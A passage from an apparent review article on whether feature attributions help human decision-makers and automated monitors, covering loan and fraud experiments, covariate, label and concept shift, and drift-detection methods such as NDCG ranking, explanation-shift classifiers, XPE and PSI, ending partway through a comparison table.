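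The second field experiment tested the effect of the explanation more directly. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had evaluators make their own decision on each loan, see the algorithm's recommendation, and then make a final decision. Some evaluators had limited information about the applicants and others had rich information. In each group, some evaluators also saw the algorithm's reasons.

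Evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone in all four conditions. According to Lu's summary on a research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, seeing the algorithm's reasons made the collaboration more valuable when evaluators had rich information and less valuable when they had limited information. Perhaps evaluators who knew little about an applicant had no way to judge the algorithm's reasons and sometimes drew the wrong conclusions from them.

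In an interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu describes an experiment that showed some loan officers the reasons for an algorithm's recommendations. Officers who saw the reasons didn't override the algorithm much more often, but they chose better when to override it. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. The article's introduction says the experiment encouraged loan officers to evaluate AI recommendations critically, which is a stronger intervention than the one Lu describes.

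The evaluators were especially good at catching mistakes when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with its explanation. If the algorithm recommends rejecting an applicant, but the main reasons on the screen are a steady job and a clean repayment record, an evaluator can see that something is wrong without understanding how the algorithm works. Most of the improvement came from correcting a small number of errors. Because the algorithm was already highly accurate, evaluators who overrode it too often made worse decisions.

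These results come closer than those of the fraud studies to what advocates of explanations promise. Evaluators used the reasons to decide when not to rely on the algorithm, and the company's own loans were at stake. But both experiments involved one kind of lending and largely the same researchers, so replication by another team elsewhere would be valuable.

### Choosing not to look

In all of these experiments, the researchers showed users the explanation. People at work can often choose whether to read it, and they may have reasons not to. Chan (2026) tested this in *Preference for Explainable AI* by giving participants the choice. They acted as loan officers for a private American lender and used a model's predictions of default to decide on real loans of $10,000.

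Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* reports that 2,512 people took part online. Each decided whether the lender should approve two loans or only one, according to Chan's (2025) *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* states that some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid.

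Some explanations showed that the model had marked borrowers down for being female or non-White. Participants who saw this were more likely to override the model, even though following it was more profitable. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment wanted to see the model's predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, since the explanations might have made them feel obliged to give up a bonus that the predictions helped them earn.

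The pattern faded when the explanations appeared to be purely financial or when the borrowers' race and sex were hidden. This supports Chan's interpretation, since people who just found explanations tedious would have avoided the financial ones too. It also limits how far the result applies, because American law prohibits lenders from using race or sex to decide who gets credit, so a loan officer's screen will not normally list them as reasons. A loan officer could still be uncomfortable seeing a closely related reason, such as a postcode or a break in employment.

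In a second experiment, Chan found that people also undervalue explanations for a reason unrelated to guilt. Participants had private information that an explanation would have helped them use to make more accurate decisions, but they were not willing to pay enough for the explanation. Suppose a loan officer knows that an applicant's two missed payments were the bank's mistake. The officer should discount a model's prediction of high risk if it was based on the missed payments, but not if it was based on the applicant's debts. An explanation is valuable because it distinguishes between the two cases, but realising this requires working through both of them beforehand, which Chan's participants generally failed to do.

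The participants were members of the public with at most a dollar at stake, so the experiment can't show how often professional loan officers avoid explanations. A professional could lose their job for ignoring evidence of discrimination, but acting on it could mean losing a bonus much larger than a dollar. The experiment does show that whether people choose to look at explanations can depend on how they are paid. The benefits in the microloan experiments may therefore shrink if evaluators have to click to see the reasons.

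### What could reconcile the results

The simplest explanation for the different results is that a model's reasons help people who can combine them with information the model lacks. The fraud analysts could already see most of the relevant information about an order, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts. If so, the analysts would learn little from a list of those signals. LIME's lists were particularly repetitive in the first fraud experiment. They used only 34 of the model's 111 inputs, and the most common input appeared in 90% of the explanations.

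*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a setting without case-by-case explanations. It examines a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing a model's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they had collected more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into a database, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the business.

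People don't automatically make good use of what they know and an algorithm doesn't. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which people predicted demand for a product with an algorithm's help. They tended to give the algorithm the same weight every time, whether or not they knew something it didn't. As a result, they followed it too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. A lender could do this once, in training, without adding ten seconds to every decision.

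Extra information can also lose its value. In *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, another microloan experiment on Lu's research page, 59 professional evaluators judged 1,000 applications, and the researchers varied the share of applications written with a language model. When the share was 15% to 30%, the evaluators approved more of the good borrowers without more defaults. When it was 60% to 75%, the applications sounded so alike that they were less useful for telling borrowers apart, and the evaluators put in less effort and made worse decisions. If explanations help only evaluators who have good information of their own, a change like this could remove the benefit even if the explanations stay the same.

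The amount of information can't be the whole answer, though, because the fraud analysts also had plenty of it. The kind of case may matter too. The analysts saw mostly orders with middling scores, which usually have some reasons to suspect fraud and some reasons not to, so conflicting reasons don't suggest that the model has made a mistake. A list of favourable reasons is much more surprising for a loan that the algorithm firmly recommends rejecting. This is speculative, but researchers could test it by showing fraud analysts explanations for orders that the system would otherwise approve or decline automatically.

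Another plausible difference is how much time people had to think. The fraud analysts spent less than a minute on most orders, and speed was part of their job. The evaluators in the disagreement experiment first made their own decision and then had to reconsider it. Yet the same procedure made little difference to accuracy when Xu and colleagues tried it on diagnoses of skin conditions, and none of the finance experiments varied only the time available. Telling evaluators that the decision is theirs may be a more direct way to encourage thinking. Lu's research page describes a field experiment in which evaluators who were told this processed information more deeply and used the AI's advice more selectively, without finding the work more tiring.

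Incentives affect both whether people look at an explanation and what they do with it. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues, described in the special-issue introduction, people estimated the prices of Airbnb rentals. Those paid for performance put in more effort and relied more on an algorithm's advice. Chan's participants also wanted the prediction when their pay depended on the outcome, but they did not want an explanation that might give them a reason to reject it. Paying for results may therefore lead staff to use a model more without making them more interested in why it gives a particular answer.

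The three fraud analysts in these experiments said that managers often adjust the analysts' goals, for instance by asking for faster decisions around Black Friday. An explanation that takes ten seconds to read might be worth the time in a quiet week, but analysts will have the least time to read it when orders pile up.

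## Kinds of distribution shift and which of them explanations can show

The experiments on clinicians, fraud analysts and loan evaluators tested whether explanations improve decisions while the data stay much the same. Whether explanations can also give early warning of a distribution shift depends on what has changed.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for a model's inputs and y for the true outcome. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out two equivalent ways to split it:

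p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how common each kind of case is, and p(y|x) is the chance of each outcome for a given kind of case. Likewise, p(y) is how common each outcome is, and p(x|y) describes what the cases with that outcome look like. The three standard kinds of shift each change one of these factors:

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. A hospital opens a cardiac unit and admits more people with weak hearts, but a patient with given test results is as likely to deteriorate as before. A lender starts advertising to students, but a student with a given income and credit history repays as often as before.
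- Label shift: p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. More patients have flu in winter, but flu causes the same symptoms. More borrowers default in a recession, but on paper they look like earlier defaulters.
- Concept shift: p(y|x) changes, and in the pure case p(x) stays the same. A hospital starts treating patients earlier, so fewer of those with the same vital signs deteriorate. Interest rates rise, so the same borrower is more likely to default.

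The example of earlier treatment comes from *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a bedside warning system. The interest-rate example is similar to one in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2021).

Real shifts rarely fit just one of these kinds. Qian and colleagues also give rising wages as an example of covariate shift, and say that a model that rates people by income may slowly fail as wages rise. If a salary of $50,000 carries the same risk as before, this is a covariate shift, and the model rates someone on that salary as well as it did before. But if prices have risen too and $50,000 buys less, the relation between salary and risk has changed, so there is also a concept shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution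 shifts*, point out that an epidemic changes how many people are ill, but mutations and partly effective vaccines can change the symptoms at the same time. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, analyses a broader class of shifts that combines covariate and label shift, because critics have found it too narrow to assume only one of them.

The classification also depends on the model's inputs. If the borrower's current interest rate were an input, a rise in rates would be a covariate shift. Many concept shifts are probably changes in a variable that nobody recorded.

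Papers define these terms differently. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes calling any change in p(x) a covariate shift, even if p(y|x) also changes. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, use "concept drift" for changes in a model's performance. A paper that reports detecting "concept drift" may therefore not have measured p(y|x).

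### Two shifts that look the same

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) points out that even covariate shift and label shift can be impossible to tell apart without outcomes. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients a week, and 50 of them have flu. If 80% of the flu patients and 10% of the others have a fever, that makes 40 + 95 = 135 patients with a fever. A model that predicts flu from fever learns that a patient with a fever has a 40/135, or about 30%, chance of having flu.

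One week 240 patients have a fever. There are at least two possible reasons:

- Flu has spread to 200 patients and causes fever as often as before (160 + 80 = 240). This is a label shift. A feverish patient now has a 67% chance of flu, so the model's 30% is far too low.
- More people have fevers, but the chance of flu given a fever is still 30%. This is a covariate shift. About 80 patients have flu, and the model is right.

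The inputs, predictions and attributions are identical in both weeks. A program that tracks any of them can detect that something has changed, but only flu tests can show whether the model is now wrong.

### Harmful shifts, harmless shifts and data faults

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that what matters for an alarm is whether a shift does harm, whatever its type. They call a shift harmful if

error on new data > error on old data + tolerance

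where the user chooses the measure of error and the tolerance. If a credit model used to be wrong on 10% of loans and the lender tolerates five more percentage points, a shift that raises the error rate to 14% is harmless and one that raises it to 16% is harmful.

Harmless shifts are common. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested ways of detecting harmful shifts without outcomes on 14 datasets. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points. Seven of the 14 shifts were harmless by this standard, including the one in the credit default data, where accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Nine of the 15 existing detectors they tried raised an alarm on at least 99% of the batches from the shifted credit data. A lender using one of those nine would have had to investigate constantly because of a shift it might well have decided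 to accept.

Nguyen and colleagues also explain why it is hard to detect whether a shift is harmful. A covariate shift lowers accuracy only if it makes the cases the model gets wrong more common, but a detector that monitors the inputs responds to any change in them. For the pneumonia model from the asthma project, a few patients with recorded normal heart rates, which its training data lacked, could reduce accuracy more than a large change in the patients' average age.

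Whether a shift harms performance also depends on the model. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) compared card transactions from an initial period with those from four later ones. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had shifted by a statistically significant amount, although with 59,054 transactions in each later period even a small shift is significant. A fraud classifier trained on the early data lost no significant performance. The F1 score of an anomaly detector, which looks for unusual transactions and is trained without fraud labels, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over the four periods. F1 combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Some of the decline may be due to a lower fraud rate.

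Whether a shift appears harmful can depend on how performance is measured. Williams and colleagues trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients a hospital would admit, then tested it on the next six years. Its AUC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, so it ranked patients at least as well as before. But its forecast of the number of beds needed was off by an average of 7.4 a day, compared with almost nothing on the original data. This shift could be harmless for a doctor comparing patients' chances of needing a bed and still cause problems for the manager who has to find the beds.

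A data fault changes the records without any change in the patients or borrowers. For example, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) studies a risk score for American veterans that checks whether a patient's albumin, a protein in the blood, is above 3.4 grams per decilitre. If a laboratory started reporting in grams per litre, a low value of 3.0 would be recorded as 30, and the score would treat it as above 3.4. Formally, both p(x) and p(y|x) would have changed, but the remedy is to convert the unit. If the hospital retrained the model instead, it would build the mistake into it.

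Missing values can cause similar faults. Williams and colleagues set blank "last admission" fields to three years, because the software could otherwise read them as zero, as if the patient had just left hospital. Time since the last admission was the model's most influential input. Attributions are good at revealing this kind of problem, because the attributions for that input would jump if a software update undid the setting.

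### Why attributions miss a pure concept shift

Attributions depend on the model, the inputs and a reference group, but not on the true outcomes. If the model, the reference group and the input distribution p(x) stay the same, the distribution of attributions does too, even if the outcomes change. This applies to SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM. More faithful explanations would not help, because they would still describe the same unchanged model. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) notes that input monitors have the same limit when outcomes arrive late.

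Attributions can reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outcome only when combined with other information. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, considers two inputs whose effects on the outcome swap. The old model's attributions stay the same, but a model trained on the new outcomes has different ones, so comparing the two models can show how the relation has changed. A lender or hospital that can train the new model, though, already has the new outcomes and can measure the old model's errors directly.

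An explanation that shows similar past cases could also reveal a concept shift if someone keeps adding recent cases with their outcomes. For example, a lender might see that one of three similar borrowers repaid, where earlier explanations showed two of three.

One exception is when a reader has information that the model lacks. For example, a loan officer may see that a variable-rate mortgage barely raised an applicant's risk score, and have reason to disagree because the officer knows that interest rates have just doubled. A program that only compares this year's attributions with last year's would not detect the problem, because the attribution hasn't changed.

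### Three worked cases

In this example, the model is f = x1 + x2, and the true outcome in the training data was also x1 + x2. The inputs are independent and normally distributed, with means of 0 and 5 and each with a variance of 1. By the formula for linear models, the SHAP values are x1 − 0 and x2 − 5, so both average zero on the training data. The table shows what happens under three changes.

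| Change | Average inputs | Average prediction | Mean SHAP values | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 5 | 5 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| The inputs swap averages | 5 and 0 | 5 | +5 and −5 | 0 |
| An input the model ignores shifts | 0 and 5 | 5 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| The true outcome becomes x1 − x2 | 0 and 5 | 5 | 0 and 0 | 10 |

In an example adapted from *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023), two inputs, x1 and x2, swap averages. The rise in x1 cancels the fall in x2, so the distribution of predictions stays the same and someone watching only the predictions would miss the shift. The SHAP values move by five standard deviations each, but so do the inputs, so an input monitor would also raise an alarm. The shift is also harmless, because the true outcome is still x1 + x2.

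The SHAP values show this shift only if the program keeps the old reference group, because recalculating the averages from the new data would make the mean SHAP values zero again.

The data may also include a third input, x3, which the model ignores and which has no effect on the outcome. If x3 shifts, an input monitor raises an alarm, but the predictions and attributions don't change. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 50,000 cases before and after the shift. To be sure of avoiding this false alarm, a lender would need SHAP values that treat the inputs as independent.

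If the true outcome becomes x1 − x2, the model's error is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2, which averages 10. This is twice the average prediction, so the model is useless. The inputs, predictions and attributions do not change, so nobody could discover the failure without outcomes. Because loan outcomes take time to arrive, a lender might keep approving bad loans for a year.

### What attributions add

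Each SHAP value is a function of the inputs, and the prediction is the sum of the SHAP values plus a constant. The distribution of predictions can therefore change only if the distribution of attributions does, and the distribution of attributions can change only if the distribution of inputs does. As the worked cases show, the inputs can shift without changing the attributions, and the attributions can shift without changing the predictions. In principle, a program that monitored all the inputs together could detect every shift that attributions can, but attributions help by picking out the changes that affect the model.

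They do this by weighting each input by how much the model uses it. Suppose that, in the invented credit score from earlier, 0.04 × utilisation + 0.5 × missed payments, average utilisation rises from 30 to 40 and the average number of missed payments rises from 0.4 to 0.6. An input dashboard that ranks changes by percentage puts missed payments first, because they rose by 50% and utilisation rose by 33%. The mean SHAP values rise by 0.4 for utilisation and 0.1 for missed payments, so the change in utilisation raises the score four times as much.

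For a linear model, you can get the same answer by multiplying the change in each input by that input's weight. Kolla and colleagues did something similar when they plotted the shift in each input of the veterans' score against its influence on the score. But when they retrained the model without the inputs they had identified this way, its performance declined just as much over time. Evidently, knowing which shifts affect a model's output doesn't always explain why its errors have grown. SHAP is more useful for complicated models, where an input has no single weight and may matter a lot for one applicant and hardly at all for another.

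Attributions can also reveal changes in how inputs combine. Mougan and colleagues simulated two inputs, each with a mean of zero, whose correlation rose from 0 to 0.2. The model had learned to multiply them. Tests on each input separately missed the change, which tests on the SHAP values detected easily. However, each SHAP value in this example is half the prediction, x1 × x2 / 2, so monitoring the predictions should have worked just as well.

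Unlike predictions, attributions reveal changes that cancel out. Suppose the credit bureau stops sending data on missed payments, so the field reads zero for everyone, while average utilisation rises from 30 to 35. The average score was 0.04 × 30 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.4 and is now 0.04 × 35 + 0 = 1.4. The mean SHAP values are +0.2 for utilisation and −0.2 for missed payments, which would lead an engineer to the broken field. The next section covers how reliably statistical tests can detect such differences in real data.

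### Inputs the model should have used

The weighting that prevents false alarms can also hide real problems, because it reflects what the model uses rather than what affects the outcome. Suppose a lender has never lent to self-employed people. Its application form has a box for self-employment, but the box is empty in all the training data, so the model gives it no weight. The lender then starts lending to self-employed people, who default more often than employees with the same income. An input monitor would immediately show that the box is now ticked on a fifth of the forms, but its attribution would stay at zero while defaults rose.

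As with the harmless x3, the input shifts but the predictions and attributions don't. The attributions can't distinguish an input the model is right to ignore from one it ignores only because it never had the chance to learn from it. They can therefore miss a harmful covariate shift as well as a concept shift. A lender that replaced its input dashboard with attribution monitoring would have fewer false alarms, but it would lose its best chance of noticing this problem before the loans went bad.

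Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found some experimental evidence that attributions can look stable while a model fails. They distorted the inputs of several datasets, including German credit records, and compared the inputs with the highest average absolute SHAP values before and after. In some cases the attributions stayed the same while false positives rose sharply for protected groups.

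The experiment supports only limited conclusions about attributions in general, for two reasons. First, Zafar and colleagues call their distortion covariate drift, but adding noise to the inputs while keeping the outcomes also weakens the relation between them, so the distortion is closer to a data fault combined with a concept shift. Second, rankings are a crude summary. When x1 and x2 swap averages in the worked case, their average absolute SHAP values both rise from about 0.8 to 5. The two inputs are still as important as each other, so a ranking would miss a shift that is obvious in the SHAP values.

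Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several checks and auditing the model if any of them raises an alarm. Their system monitors attributions and the joint distribution of the inputs, and it estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. The input check should catch the self-employed applicants. But none of the checks uses true outcomes, so none would detect a change in the outcome from x1 + x2 to x1 − x2.

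## Monitoring a model automatically through its feature attributions

Attribution monitoring leaves the reading of explanations to a program, which works in four steps:

1. Take a set of reference cases, such as last year's loan applications, and compute the attribution of every input in each case.
2. Collect new cases into a batch, such as a day's applications, and compute their attributions with the same model and method.
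3. Measure how far the two sets of attributions differ.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference passes a threshold.

The programs differ mainly in the third step. Cloud services average the attributions for each input feature, while some researchers train a classifier on all the attributions.

### Comparing average attributions

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, compares rankings. Its service sorts the inputs by their average attribution in the reference data and again in the new data. It then computes a score called NDCG:

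NDCG = Σ a(input in place i of the new ranking) / log2(i + 1), divided by the same sum for the reference ranking

Here a is the input's average attribution in the reference data. A score of 1 means that the ranking hasn't changed, and the service raises an alert below 0.90. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the example of a college admissions model:

| Input | Reference data | New data |
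|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| School grades | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The new ranking puts class rank first, so its sum is 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715. The reference ranking's sum is 0.70/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.040. The score is 0.715/1.040 = 0.69, which sets off an alert.

The new attributions affect this score only through their order. If they were 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19, the model would be using its inputs very differently, but the score would be a perfect 1. If SAT scores and grades swapped places, the score would be 0.93, still above the threshold. An alert also doesn't identify the input responsible. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the log has no field for that input because the score combines all the inputs.

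Google's service instead compares the size of attributions. For each feature, it averages the absolute attributions in the reference data and in the new data, and raises an alert if the two averages differ too much. Taly and Sato (2021) point out in *Monitoring feature attributions* that this difference is in the same units as the prediction, so an engineer can tell how much it matters.

But absolute values ignore direction. The invented credit score from earlier was 0.04 × utilisation + 0.5 × missed payments, with an average utilisation of 30. If half the applicants have a utilisation of 5 and half have 55, the SHAP value for utilisation is −1 for the first group and +1 for the second. If every new applicant has 55, it is +1 for all of them. The average risk score has risen by one point, but the average absolute attribution for utilisation is still 1.

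Taly and Sato also describe a success from October 2019, when a Google engineer received an alert that one input to a large recommendation model had lost importance. The model's accuracy had dropped sharply at the same time. The input came from another team, and a change to that team's infrastructure had left it missing in many cases. The engineer quickly retrained the model, which then relied more on two other inputs, and its accuracy recovered.

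This shows that attribution monitoring can catch a real fault in a system with billions of users, but not that the alert came sooner than one from a simpler monitor would have. A count of missing values would presumably have revealed the same fault. Companies are also more likely to blog about alerts that worked than about false alarms.

### Training a classifier on attributions

Mougan and colleagues train a second model, a classifier, to detect what they call explanation shift, a difference between the first model's attributions on old and new data. They label each old case 0 and each new case 1, and train the classifier to predict the label from the attributions alone. They then measure its AUC (here, the chance that it ranks a random new case above a random old one) on cases left out of its training. If the AUC is about 0.5, the classifier can't distinguish old attributions from new ones,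 and the program reports no shift.

The fewer the test cases, the further above 0.5 the AUC must be to indicate a change. If nothing has changed, the standard error of the AUC with n old and n new test cases is about √((2n + 1) / (12n²)), which is 0.041 for 100 cases of each kind and 0.013 for 1,000. An AUC of 0.55 could therefore easily occur by chance with 100 cases of each kind, but would rarely do so with 1,000.

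The classifier gives one result for all the inputs together and accounts for the size of the attributions. Mougan and colleagues mostly use logistic regression for it, so an engineer can read its weights to see which inputs' attributions have changed. Their reference cases come from data that the original model did not train on. Otherwise the classifier might only detect that the model fits its training cases unusually well.

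### Tests against rival monitors

The fullest comparison is in the thesis by Mougan Navarro, who gradually increased the size of a shift and measured how closely each monitor's score rose with it. In the first test, the outcome was x1 × x2 + x3, and the correlation between x1 and x2 grew from zero. The second test used American census data on income. The model was trained on one racial group, and a growing share of the new data came from a group not in the training data.

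The table gives the correlation between shift size and each monitor's score. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The Wasserstein distance is how far values have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

| Monitor | Growing correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
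| Ranking of attributions (NDCG) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| KS test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Wasserstein distance of predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| KS test on predictions | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Model's uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The classifier on attributions did well throughout, and much better than the ranking that AWS uses. But when a new group appeared, the simple KS test on the inputs did just as well. The Wasserstein distance of the predictions, which requires no attributions, came close in every column, so the classifier's gains are quite small for a method that takes more computation.

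The first column probably also makes the classifier trained on inputs look worse than it is. The classifiers appear to have been logistic regressions, which add up their inputs and so can't detect a change in how two inputs combine. The SHAP values already contain the product x1 × x2, so a simple classifier can use it. A classifier made of decision trees might have detected the change from the inputs too.

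A high correlation with the size of the shift isn't quite what a hospital or lender needs either. A monitor that gave no signal on normal data and jumped to its maximum at the first sign of a shift would be an excellent alarm, but its output would correlate poorly with the shift's size.

In further tests, Mougan Navarro trained models on Californian census data from 2014 and applied them to 2018 data from California, other states and Puerto Rico. The income model's attributions changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, mainly because of place of birth. This is plausible, but a high AUC means only that the attributions look different in Puerto Rico, and the predictions there might still be good. The ranking of places also seems fragile. For a model that predicts long commutes, the 2023 paper by Mougan and colleagues puts Puerto Rico furthest from California, while the thesis puts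 Kansas furthest.

A fixed AUC threshold would not work for every model. When Mougan Navarro paired different prediction models with different classifiers, the same shift gave AUCs from 0.52 to 0.63. An engineer therefore has to set the threshold separately for each model, using data without a shift.

### Predicting which shifted inputs do harm

None of these monitors shows whether a shift makes the model worse. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, take on that harder task. Their method, XPE, estimates how much a shift has increased the model's loss (a measure of its error) and divides the increase among the inputs:

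1. Match each new case to an old case. The program uses optimal transport, which finds the matching that moves the data as little as possible overall.
2. Assume that the new case has the same outcome as its old match.
3. Shift some of the new case's inputs back to their old values, run the model and compute the loss.
4. Repeat this for different sets of inputs, and use Shapley values to work out how much each input's shift adds to the loss.

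Suppose a lender rejects applicants who score above 3 on the invented credit model. An earlier applicant with a utilisation of 30 and one missed payment scored 1.7, got the loan and repaid it. The matching new applicant has a utilisation of 80 and two missed payments, scores 4.2 and is rejected. The program treats this applicant as someone who would also have repaid, so it counts the rejection as a mistake.

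| Utilisation | Missed payments | Score | Decision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 4.2 | Reject | 1 |
| 30 (shifted back) | 2 | 2.2 | Approve | 0 |
| 80 | 1 (shifted back) | 3.7 | Reject | 1 |
| 30 (shifted back) | 1 (shifted back) | 1.7 | Approve | 0 |

Shifting utilisation back always corrects the mistake and shifting missed payments back never does, so XPE attributes the whole loss to utilisation. Ordinary SHAP values would have changed for both inputs, by 2.0 and 0.5, although the change in missed payments caused none of the loss.

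The second step is the crucial one. If the utilisation of 80 is a recording error, the applicant is probably as likely to repay as the old one. If the applicant really has borrowed that much more, the model may be right to reject them, and the program will then report a mistake that doesn't exist. Decker and colleagues prove that if the outcome probabilities of matched cases differ by at most ε, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the estimated loss is wrong by at most 2ε. This bound is reassuring when the shift comes from a dirty lens or a faulty sensor, but it offers little protection in a recession, when ε may be large and is unknown.

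To test XPE, Decker and colleagues distorted images in ways that mimic camera faults, restored parts of each image and measured how much of the loss disappeared. They then correlated this with the loss the method had attributed to those parts. On chest X-rays, the correlation was between 0.25 and 0.79, depending on the distortion. For plain differences in SHAP values, which are close to what the cloud services track, it was between −0.01 and 0.08. This suggests that ordinary attribution monitoring is a poor guide to what is damaging a model.

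XPE had more mixed results in two other tests. When the researchers removed the 5% of each X-ray that XPE ranked as most responsible for the drop in performance and retrained the model, 96% of the drop remained. They also tried four tabular datasets, one of them on bank marketing, replacing a quarter of the values in one column with the average. XPE's correlation with the true change in loss was 0.43 for one of the eight combinations of dataset and model and at most 0.12 for the other seven. Plain attribution differences did even worse, so neither method was much help in predicting the harm on the kind of data that lenders use.

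### Explaining a loss of accuracy after the fact

Once the outcomes arrive, a lender can measure the loss of accuracy directly and divide it among possible causes. Suppose a lender's applicants were originally half employees and half self-employed, and its model was wrong about 5% of the employees and 15% of the self-employed, for an overall error rate of 10%. Now 80% of applicants are self-employed, and the model is wrong about 20% of them and still 5% of the employees, so the overall error rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%.

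The lender wants to know how much of the seven-point rise comes from the new mix of applicants. If the mix changes first, the overall error rate goes from 10% to 13% and then to 17%, so the mix adds 3 points. If the error rate among the self-employed changes first, the overall rate goes from 10% to 12.5% and then to 17%, so the mix adds 4.5. Averaging over both orders, as Shapley values do, gives 3.75 points for the mix and 3.25 for the higher error rate among the self-employed. That higher error rate deserves a closer look because it may be a concept shift.

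More advanced methods apply the same idea to many causes at once. Decker and colleagues describe how Budhathoki and others attribute a change in the data to particular mechanisms using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Decker and colleagues object that a company rarely knows the full graph. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) proposes TRIPODD, a method that tests whether a model's average loss has changed and links the change to particular inputs. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses changes in SHAP values to diagnose why supply-chain forecasts have gone wrong.

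Methods that need outcomes can't give a warning before the outcomes arrive. They may still save a lender months of retraining on the wrong data, and they avoid the assumption that makes XPE fragile.

### Detection delay and false alarms

Detection delay is the time from the start of a shift to the first alarm, at a stated false-alarm rate. Without that rate, the delay means very little. For example, a monitor that ignores the data and raises an alarm on a random 20% of days will "detect" a shift on the fifth day on average. A genuine monitor that takes eight days, with false alarms on 1% of normal days, looks slower. But in a year without any shift, the random monitor raises about 73 false alarms and the genuine one about four.

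Comparing two monitors fairly requires setting their thresholds so that both raise the same number of false alarms on data that has not shifted, then measuring which one detects a real shift first. If a new monitor alarms sooner only because it alarms more often, an engineer could get the same benefit by lowering the threshold on the old one.

Testing many inputs separately every day leads to frequent false alarms. If a program tests 20 independent inputs a day and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm per day is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Testing 20 attributions separately has the same problem. Mougan and colleagues' classifier reduces it by running one test for all the attributions together.

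Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms over 30 simulated days on census data with 14 inputs. One of the monitors was the population stability index (PSI), which is popular in credit scoring. It sorts an input's values into bins and computes

PSI = Σ (new share − reference share) × ln(new share / reference share)

Singh used ten bins and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. With a large reference set and no shift, the index for one input averages about 9 divided by the number of new cases. For a batch of 50, that average is 0.18, so random variation alone will push some of the 14 inputs past the threshold almost every day. The index raised false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50, on about 12 days with batches of 150, on fewer than 2 with batches of 200 and on none with batches of 300.

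Maximum mean discrepancy, one of the other methods, hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it missed nearly every real shift. The KS test did best, detecting the strongest shift on up to 90% of days. Singh recommends the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for each test by the number of tests, and writes that it greatly reduced false alarms. However, the paper's detailed tables show the same number of false alarms with and without the correction, so this experiment is poor evidence for it.

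*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* reports a similar problem with another measure of input drift. The measure sometimes triggered alerts among 22 inputs before any shift began, and the alerts after that did not track the size of the shift.

These results concern input monitors. The studies of attribution monitors mostly address other questions. Mougan Navarro's correlations measure how well a score follows the size of a shift, Decker and colleagues test whether a method identifies the responsible input, and Zafar and colleagues compare attributions before and after a single distortion. Advocates of attribution monitoring claim that it gives earlier warning than an input test with the same number of false alarms, but none of these measures shows whether it does. A fairly simple experiment could test the claim by running both monitors on the same stream of loan applications, with matched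 false-alarm rates and a shift that starts on a known day.

### Attribution monitoring and its alternatives

Without such an experiment, the choice between monitors has to rest mostly on what each one can detect.

| Monitor | When it can raise an alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input tests | As soon as a batch is complete | Alarms about inputs the model doesn't use |
| Prediction monitoring | As soon as a batch is complete | Misses changes that cancel out |
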